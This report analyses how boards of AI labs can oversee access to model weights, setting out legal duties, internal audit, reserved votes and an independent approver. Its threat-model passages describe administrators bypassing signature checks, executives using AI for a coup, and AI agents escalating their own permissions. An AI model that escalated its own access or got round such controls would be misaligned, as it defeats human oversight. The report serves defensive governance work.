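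NYDFS requires the security chief to report to the governing body "in writing at least annually", so a company lawyer could not replace the report with an oral briefing, as happened at Twitter. The report covers the company's policies, its material risks and the program's overall effectiveness. Since a 2023 amendment, it must also include plans for fixing material inadequacies, according to Cullen and Dykman's *New York State Cybersecurity Regulation Expanded to Include New Requirements*. The security chief must raise other material issues in good time, without waiting for the annual report.

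The 2023 amendment also requires members of the governing body to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with advisers if necessary. They must regularly review management's reports and confirm that the program has enough resources. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) notes that the rule defines "senior governing body" broadly. A committee of the board qualifies. If a company has no board or equivalent, the senior officer in charge of cybersecurity qualifies, so the same person may both give and receive the security reports.

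The rules on access are stricter than Delaware law. Companies must limit each person's access to what the job requires and limit the number of privileged accounts. At least once a year, they must review everyone's privileges and remove any that are no longer needed. The compliance vendor ComplianceForge lists this annual review among the core parts of the rule. Companies do not have to report the results to directors unless the review reveals something material.

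If this rule did apply to a lab, its model weights would almost certainly count as protected information, which includes business information whose disclosure would seriously harm the company. The yearly review might then reveal the administrator's edit to the approver list, up to 12 months after it was made. The directors would hear about it sooner only if the security chief knew of it and considered it material.

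The chief executive takes personal responsibility for the annual certification by signing it, and so has a reason to ask hard questions first. The signature gives less assurance when the doubts are about the chief executive's own access.

### Rules for listed companies

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it became subject to two sets of federal rules that already applied to Alphabet. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year. At large companies, the outside auditor must test those controls too.

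The tests cover access permissions. Auditors first identify the systems that supply data for the financial statements, such as billing, payroll and the general ledger. They typically obtain a list of each system's users and compare a sample of new access grants with the approvals behind them. They check how quickly departing employees lost their access, who has administrator rights, and whether anyone can both make and approve the same change. If they find a serious weakness, they must tell the board's audit committee in writing.

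An auditor who applied the same tests to a lab's research clusters might well catch the edited approver list. But auditors look for ways someone could falsify the accounts, and copying a model's weights does not alter any entry in them. The weights should arguably be included, because the controls in question extend to preventing unauthorized use of assets when that use could materially affect the accounts. A leading model may be a lab's most valuable asset, but its value barely appears on the balance sheet because companies generally record research spending as an expense.

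The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, made a similar argument in its lawsuit against SolarWinds. Federal law on accounting controls requires companies to ensure that people access assets only as management has authorized, and the SEC argued that this requirement covered SolarWinds's software and networks. In July 2024 a federal judge ruled that the law does not extend to cybersecurity controls unrelated to accounting. McDermott's *SEC dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit* reports that the SEC later dropped the rest of the case. An auditor could therefore leave model weights out of the section 404 tests with fairly little legal risk.

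The SEC's 2023 disclosure rule deals with boards more directly. A listed company's annual report must describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what role management plays, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The company must also name any committee responsible and explain how that committee learns about the risks, according to a summary on JD Supra. Alphabet's public statement that its Risk and Compliance Committee oversees cybersecurity is one such disclosure.

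The rule requires companies to describe their oversight but not to improve it. A company whose directors heard about security once in two years could comply by describing this accurately. The SEC proposed requiring companies to state how often the board discussed the subject, but dropped this from the final rule. The rule also doesn't require companies to disclose how many people have access.

These obligations reach Anthropic at different times:

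- *Serious incidents*: since listing, Anthropic has had to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify. An authorized increase in the number of approvers would not.
- *Board oversight*: Anthropic must describe it in its first annual report, due by about the end of March 2027 if its financial year follows the calendar. The law firm Cooley notes that the requirement applies to all companies.
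- *Section 404*: under the SEC's long-standing allowance for new listings, management's assessment and the auditor's opinion can wait for the second annual report, in early 2028.

Delaware's duty of oversight applied to Anthropic's directors before the listing, but far more shareholders can now try to enforce it.

### What the AI rules add

Laws written for AI developers do cover model weights, but they place nearly all their duties on the company.

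| Rule | Main duties on the company | Duties involving directors | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | They must receive staff safety disclosures every quarter | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None known | From January 2027 |
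| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo yearly independent audits, from 2028 | None known | From January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; secure the weights | A board committee or similar body should oversee this work | Voluntary, since 2025 |

California's act requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the act. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This partly makes up for a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special procedure for complaints about the chief executive.

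The anonymous channel is only for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who noticed several dozen new names on an approver list might not qualify, and the change might not break the law or put the public in serious danger.

SB 53 could have a larger effect through Delaware law. SolarWinds's directors had a stronger defence because the company's weak security had not broken any law. A large AI developer in California must follow the framework it publishes, including what it says about protecting unreleased weights. If its staff ignored those commitments, the company could be breaking the law, and directors who knew and did nothing would have a weaker defence than SolarWinds's directors. This gives labs a reason to describe their access controls vaguely, since vague commitments are harder to break.

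New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent of the annual report that the state's financial cybersecurity rule requires security chiefs to make to the governing body. Legislators could have used that rule as a model for informing directors, since the state placed its new office for AI developers inside NYDFS, the department that enforces it. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, summarizes the Act's main requirements.

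Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes SB 315 as the first state law to do so. An auditor could examine who has access to the weights, but how much the directors learn will depend on the scope of the audit and who receives the full findings.

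The EU code goes furthest on the role of governing bodies. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories agree to divide responsibility for severe risks among levels of the company. One way to do this is to give oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee. Someone, such as the head of internal audit, must also give the overseeing body assurance that risk management is adequate.

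The code's security provisions call for signatories to limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it, and to audit those authorizations at least every six months. New York requires banks to review employees' access privileges half as often. The code does not specifically require directors to see the audit results, although they would be an obvious part of the assurance a committee receives.

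None of these rules requires a governing body to make access decisions itself. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general come closer, since they commit the company to giving its safety committee a right to approve security actions, but they bind only OpenAI.

### Whether board duties improve security

Research on this question is thin, and it is hard to interpret because a board that pays more attention may also discover more breaches. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a breach than companies without one. The link came mostly from newly formed committees and weakened as committees became established.

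This may be because directors need time to become effective, or because companies form these committees when they already have a problem, as SolarWinds did the month after it discovered the attack. Companies that keep a committee for many years may also be better managed in general. The committees in the study were mostly voluntary, so we can learn little from the results about what happens when a law imposes the duty.

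Kwon and Johnson (2014) came closer to that question in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*. They found that health care organizations that invested in security before a failure had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. The benefit was smaller when the investment followed pressure from regulators. This supports the common objection that companies under a legal duty do what satisfies the regulator, which may not prevent theft. However, the study examined spending, not boards.

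Critics of board duties have a strong example in Boeing. Two committees oversaw safety and quality, one made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. After the panel blew out, federal inspectors alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. The directors had plenty of reports, and the court accepted that they were trying, but the factory's problems continued. Nobody can know whether those problems would have been worse without the reports.

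A board can easily produce the right documents without exercising oversight, as SolarWinds shows. Two months after its only briefing, the committee amended its charter to mention cybersecurity explicitly. The charter would then have looked complete to a lawyer, but the committee received no further briefing before the attack. The Boeing ruling confirms how hard it is to sue directors, but Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, still advise them to consider reviewing their reporting systems to make sure that the oversight is meaningful.

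The paperwork objection is weaker against a duty to report specific facts, like the software figures that angered one of Twitter's directors in 2021. A bank's directors might react similarly if the annual report that New York requires included the number of people with special privileges and how it had changed. But the rule lets the security chief decide how much detail to include, and he may work for the executive who would have to explain the figures.

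## Proposals for giving boards a say over access changes

A board can ask for more than the law requires. Directors could send auditors to check who has access, reserve certain decisions for themselves, or have the permission software notify them of changes. They could also have the people who approve access and run security report to someone other than the chief executive. Only some of these measures can stop a change before it takes effect.

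### Internal audit

Later proposals for internal audit at AI labs build on the case Jonas Schuett made in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and rely on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. Internal auditors report to the board and give directors a second source of information. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

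Gomez and colleagues describe how internal audit might work at a lab. The head of internal audit lists the activities worth examining, including access controls and the power to override them, and ranks these activities by risk. The head then proposes an audit plan, usually for a year, which the board or one of its committees approves. Auditors test each activity and report their findings to management and the board, naming a person responsible for fixing each problem.

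Directors decide what the auditors look at first when they approve the plan. In the paper's illustrative list of risks, theft of model weights by a state scores 15 and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8. A board that accepted a similar ranking might wait a long time for an audit of insider access, because companies typically audit moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months.

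In the hypothetical access request, an audit would not have stopped the administrator, but directors would have learned about the extra approvers, perhaps months later. Gomez and colleagues also describe faster methods, including rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, and continuous auditing, in which software repeats the checks automatically. For a list that should contain six names, a daily automated comparison would cost very little and reveal the edit by the next morning.

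A lab can hire its own auditors, outsource the work or combine the two. Employees can examine permission records without sending them outside the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it has to see sensitive information to be useful. Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists. This suits access permissions because the specialists could work from written answers while only employees read the logs. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk largely from written answers. A lab can also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

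Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge whether a control makes sense on paper, but they need logs and settings to check whether the software enforces it. Without that evidence, they should say that they can offer only "limited assurance". Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its incident-handling procedures but left known flaws unpatched until hackers exploited them in 2017.

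Few labs have publicly committed to any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, got zero for internal audit. Microsoft got the highest score, 50%, and Anthropic got 25%. The scores measure what the companies commit to in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. Google DeepMind got only 10%, for example, although Alphabet has an internal audit team that tests its cybersecurity controls.

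Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He also suggests that auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An administrator who received a suspicious instruction to widen access could report it to them without waiting for the next scheduled audit.

### Reserved decisions and automatic notice

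A board that wants to reserve decisions about access would first need a written list of the changes that require its consent. Management would bring each proposed change on the list to a committee for a vote. A chief executive who follows the rules would not make a listed change without the committee's approval. If a chief executive ordered one anyway, the administrator could tell them that the committee hadn't approved it, which is easier than objecting to a superior on the basis of one's own judgment.

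The list should describe access changes by their effects, because the names of systems change. If OpenAI replaced AccessManager, a rule about "the approver list in AccessManager" would become useless, but a rule about any change that lets one person acting alone read unreleased weights would still apply.

For model releases, Sharma similarly recommends that boards specify in advance who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to record their reasons before the release, because the chief executive "should not be able to proceed first and explain later". If management bypasses a safeguard, the responsible committee should hear about it promptly and receive a plan to correct the problem. His reasoning applies even more strongly to access, since a company can withdraw a model from sale but cannot recover a copy of its weights.

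For changes that do not justify a vote, the permission software would automatically notify a board committee whenever someone changed a specified setting. The message would list what changed, who requested and approved it, when it expires, and how many people had access before and after. It should go directly to the committee, at an address that management cannot edit. Twitter's figures went through several executives before a committee saw them, and by then they showed a decline.

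Notices should cover AI agents too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that reports on internal use state the privilege level at which models run commands, how much of their code enters production without human review, and whether they can escalate their own access. If an agent gave itself a new permission, access would change without any person having asked for it, so the committee should hear about it immediately. Anthropic's planned central records might supply such notices, if they cover permissions.

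A notice cannot stop a change, and it comes too late if someone has already copied the weights. It is most useful for changes that create an opportunity for misuse, such as new names on an approver list, because the committee can have them reversed before anyone uses them.

### Limits on the most senior insiders

The designers of most security controls assume that the company's leaders are trying to protect the model. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if the leaders are not. They argue that a few people with sole control of very advanced AI could use it to seize power over a country. A chief executive might keep the most capable model for himself, or order AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.

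This scenario requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking. The authors wrote in April 2025 that such AI was much more advanced than the systems of the time but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Most of the recommended controls would also hinder an executive who wanted to sell the weights, so a board might want them even if it thought a coup unlikely.

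The report calls for security that works against "even the most senior insiders". Its main recommendations on access are:

- People should reach models without safeguards only through interfaces that log their use, or only with permission from several people.
- Different teams should control different stages of development, so that nobody can tamper with the whole process.
- More than one person should review all code used in developing a model.
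- The lab should take a digital fingerprint of each model after training and store it in several safe places.
- A team of testers should try to get around all of these controls under realistic conditions.

A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the weights. The code changes if somebody alters the weights, so it protects against hidden loyalties. It doesn't protect against theft, because copying the weights leaves the code the same.

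Requiring permission from several people helps only if one of them can refuse the chief executive. A board could give one approver that independence by taking control of their appointment, pay and dismissal. The software would then block specified actions, such as exporting weights or removing a safeguard from the permission system, until this person approved them. This is the most direct of the proposals here because it can stop an action at any hour without a director having to step in.

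Keeping one approver on duty at all times would also cost more than it seems, because a week has 168 hours and covering them takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A lab could manage with fewer if they were on call at night. Internal auditors should not serve as approvers, because they would then be auditing their own decisions.

The report also warns that two people could conspire to write and approve harmful code. An independent approver makes this harder, because the chief executive cannot simply promote or dismiss the approver, but bribery and friendship would still work.

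### A security chief with a direct line to the board

A security chief knows more about access than any director but usually depends on the chief executive for their job. Under a direct reporting line, the security chief would give a board committee written reports that management could comment on but not edit, and would meet the committee without other executives present. New York already requires security chiefs at banks to submit written reports. A lab's board could go further by requiring the committee's consent before anyone dismisses the security chief or cuts their pay.

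Under such a rule, Parag Agrawal would have had to persuade Twitter's directors before dismissing Peiter Zatko. They might have agreed, but they would have heard Zatko's account first.

A direct line cannot prevent any particular change, and the security chief has an interest in making the department's work look good. The committee can apply Schuett's distinction by asking the security chief who has access and then asking the auditors whether the answer is reliable.

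### An example with 600 changes

Suppose a lab makes 600 access changes in a month. Its board has an independent approver and a committee of three non-executive directors. Software sorts each change by the setting it affects, so the requester cannot choose the category.

| Kind of change | Number | Who decides | What the directors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine grants, removals and expiries within the policy | 552 | The usual approvers, or the system | Monthly totals |
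| Exceptions and other notable changes | 45 | Managers and security staff | A short notice of each one |
| Changes that weaken control over the weights | 3 | The committee, at management's request | A written case and a vote |

Of the 45 notable changes, 20 extended access beyond the usual 14 days, 12 replaced one approver with another, eight gave AI agents new permissions and five used the emergency route.

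Three more serious changes need the committee's prior approval. A research director wants to remove the second approver for weights during a two-week experiment. The committee refuses because the researchers can get faster approvals by adding someone to the night shift. An engineering manager wants to expand the approver list from six people to 40, and the committee allows ten. The head of infrastructure wants to give a new employee administrator rights over the approval system itself. The committee agrees on condition that the new administrator cannot save changes alone.

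Directors therefore see 48 of the 600 changes (8%) individually and vote on three (0.5%). If they spend a minute on each of the 45 notices and 20 minutes on each vote, the work takes one hour and 45 minutes a month.

The committee still needs the totals for routine changes. If 290 of these changes were new grants and 262 were removals or expiries, the lab would end the month with 28 more grants in force. At that rate it would add 336 in a year without any unusual changes, much as Twitter's access grew through hiring. The lab could also notify the committee whenever the number of people able to read the weights rose by more than 10% in a quarter.

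The lab also needs to catch misclassified changes. If five serious changes were among the 1,656 classified as routine in a quarter, auditors who checked 60 of those at random would miss all five about 83% of the time. Software that compares every change with the committee's list would do much better. It should also add up small changes over several months, because otherwise the engineering manager could get his 34 extra approvers one at a time.

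Suppose the approval service fails at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and engineers cannot reach the files they need to rescue a training run. Waiting for a vote would take too long, so two engineers on duty use the emergency route to suspend the usual approvals. The system immediately alerts the independent approver and the committee's chair. The usual approvals resume after 24 hours unless the independent approver agrees to an extension, and only the committee can extend the suspension beyond 72 hours. Auditors later read the record of what the engineers did.

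A day is long enough to copy a model, so the emergency route should keep the limits on moving data out of the system and always require two people. Otherwise, a chief executive who lost a vote could declare an emergency to get around it. But anyone on duty who suspects a theft should be able to block an account alone and at once, and tell the committee afterwards.

### Whether an administrator can switch the controls off

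The committee in the example voted against removing the requirement for a second approver. If an administrator can still remove it in the settings, the vote makes doing so a breach of company rules but does not prevent it. The same administrator might also be able to redirect the notices or change how the software sorts requests.

A lab can enforce the consent requirement in software. The permission system could reject any change to certain settings unless it was signed with a digital key that only the independent approver held. An administrator acting alone might still be able to rewrite the program that checks signatures, or bypass it by reading the files directly from the machines that store them. Changes to the checking program therefore need the independent approver's signature as well, and the storage system has to enforce the same rule. Logs should go to a separate system that the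 lab's administrators cannot erase.

Somebody has to administer that separate system too. Gomez and colleagues mention this problem with automated auditing, where the tools need oversight of their own and the chain of checking could continue forever. In practice, a lab can stop adding checks once an abuse would require enough people who report to different managers. One administrator can abuse ordinary settings alone, but if a change needs a signature from outside management, the administrator needs an accomplice in another reporting line. If a third team controls the storage machines, two people may not be enough.

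Published controls at leading labs are not yet meant to stop sophisticated insiders, who would very likely include an administrator of the permission system. Anthropic's standard is not meant to stop them, and neither are the controls described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which used Anthropic's published reports to describe the security of a typical frontier company.

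AI agents could weaken the arrangement further. If agents take over administration, a chief executive may no longer need to persuade any employee to break a rule. Forethought recommends training models to refuse to help anyone get around security, and configuring them to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. A lab could extend the alerts to attempts to disable access controls. These safeguards would work only if nobody had altered the model, so the lab would still need to control who has access to it.

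A board can commission a test of whether its votes have any practical effect. Schuett suggests that internal auditors commission outside testers to look for security weaknesses. The board could ask such testers to use an administrator's permissions to try to remove the second approver without the board's consent. The control passes if the system refuses. If the change goes through but the committee's chair gets an alert within minutes, the board has notice but no veto. If the system neither blocks the change nor alerts the chair, the board's right to decide has no practical effect.

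### Delay and lack of expertise

Audits can cause delays, and managers will object that directors slow everything down. Schuett thinks an internal audit of OpenAI's risk assessments for GPT-4 might have postponed the model's release by weeks or months, and he considers such a delay worthwhile. Votes on access are a smaller burden if the list of changes that require them is short. In the example, 597 of the 600 changes go ahead without waiting for a director.

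A slow committee could leave the lab with more standing access than before, because researchers who expect a long wait may ask for broader access than they need or keep it for longer. The committee should therefore promise an answer within a day or two. Sharma suggests that, before approving a launch, a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay to find out whether the company could afford to use its own safeguards. A board could run a smaller version of this test for access by asking how a two-day wait would affect a large experiment.

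A decision reserved for the board usually depends on a question that any experienced director can handle, such as why one person should be able to do alone what previously took two. But directors often lack the expertise to judge a technical request, and their advisers may want a particular answer. They therefore need help when engineers insist that an experiment is impossible under the existing rule. The independent approver or an outside specialist could check that claim. Schuett proposes addressing the shortage of qualified auditors by training experienced auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, but this takes time, so a lab that starts now would have to rely on outside specialists at first.

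### Directors as security risks

Directors have other jobs, travel often and may read board papers on personal devices, so a foreign intelligence service might find a director easier to hack than the lab.

The committee needs to know how many people can open the weights, which access rule changed and why. Its members do not need a list of those people or permission to read the weights. If the committee has to see names, members can read them in a secure room at the lab and leave the papers there. Gomez and colleagues recommend similar precautions for auditors, including isolated workspaces and access that expires.

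The design should also limit what a thief could do with a director's account. If every change requires both a request from management and the committee's consent, someone who stole a director's credentials could not grant access on their own.

Forethought's advice partly conflicts with this caution. It recommends sharing powerful capabilities with several trusted groups, possibly including the board, so that executives are not the only people who can use them. Using a model through a monitored interface is much less dangerous than holding its weights, so a lab could give directors monitored access without giving them the weights. Where even that seems too risky, Forethought says trusted groups should at least be able to monitor how others use the model. Monitoring is probably the better choice for most boards.

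### Loyal boards and powerful boards

Some boards would approve whatever the chief executive wanted. At SpaceX, directors depend on Elon Musk's votes, and Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of the proposals would make a loyal director independent, and a board would gain very little from them if it appointed a weak approver and ignored its auditors.

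Forethought argues for setting up the controls even though a determined leader might remove them. Removing them would be conspicuous, and many people who would abuse an easy opportunity would not work to create one. A chief executive who had to ask even a friendly committee to remove the second approver would leave a dated record of the request, which a later board, a court or an attorney general could use. Where one person controls the board, a contract with someone outside the company would be a stronger safeguard, because the person in control could not cancel it alone.

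The opposite worry is that the board becomes too powerful. If the aim is to keep a small group from controlling a very capable model, moving control from one executive to three directors is a modest improvement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise a similar concern about committees that interpret the rules AI systems follow. They warn that such a committee could stage a coup if the systems deferred to it completely.

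The answer is to give the committee only the power to veto wider access. It could not request a change, hold administrator rights or instruct the independent approver to approve a change. A veto would leave existing permissions in force, so the committee could not use it to lock out an executive or take control of a model.

A board with only a veto over new access could not immediately cut off a chief executive it discovered was misusing a model. For that, it would need a separate emergency power to suspend a named person's access, with a short time limit and a requirement that several directors agree. Directors could still misuse this power in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, so the board should have to notify an outside body, such as a trust or a regulator, as soon as it uses the power.
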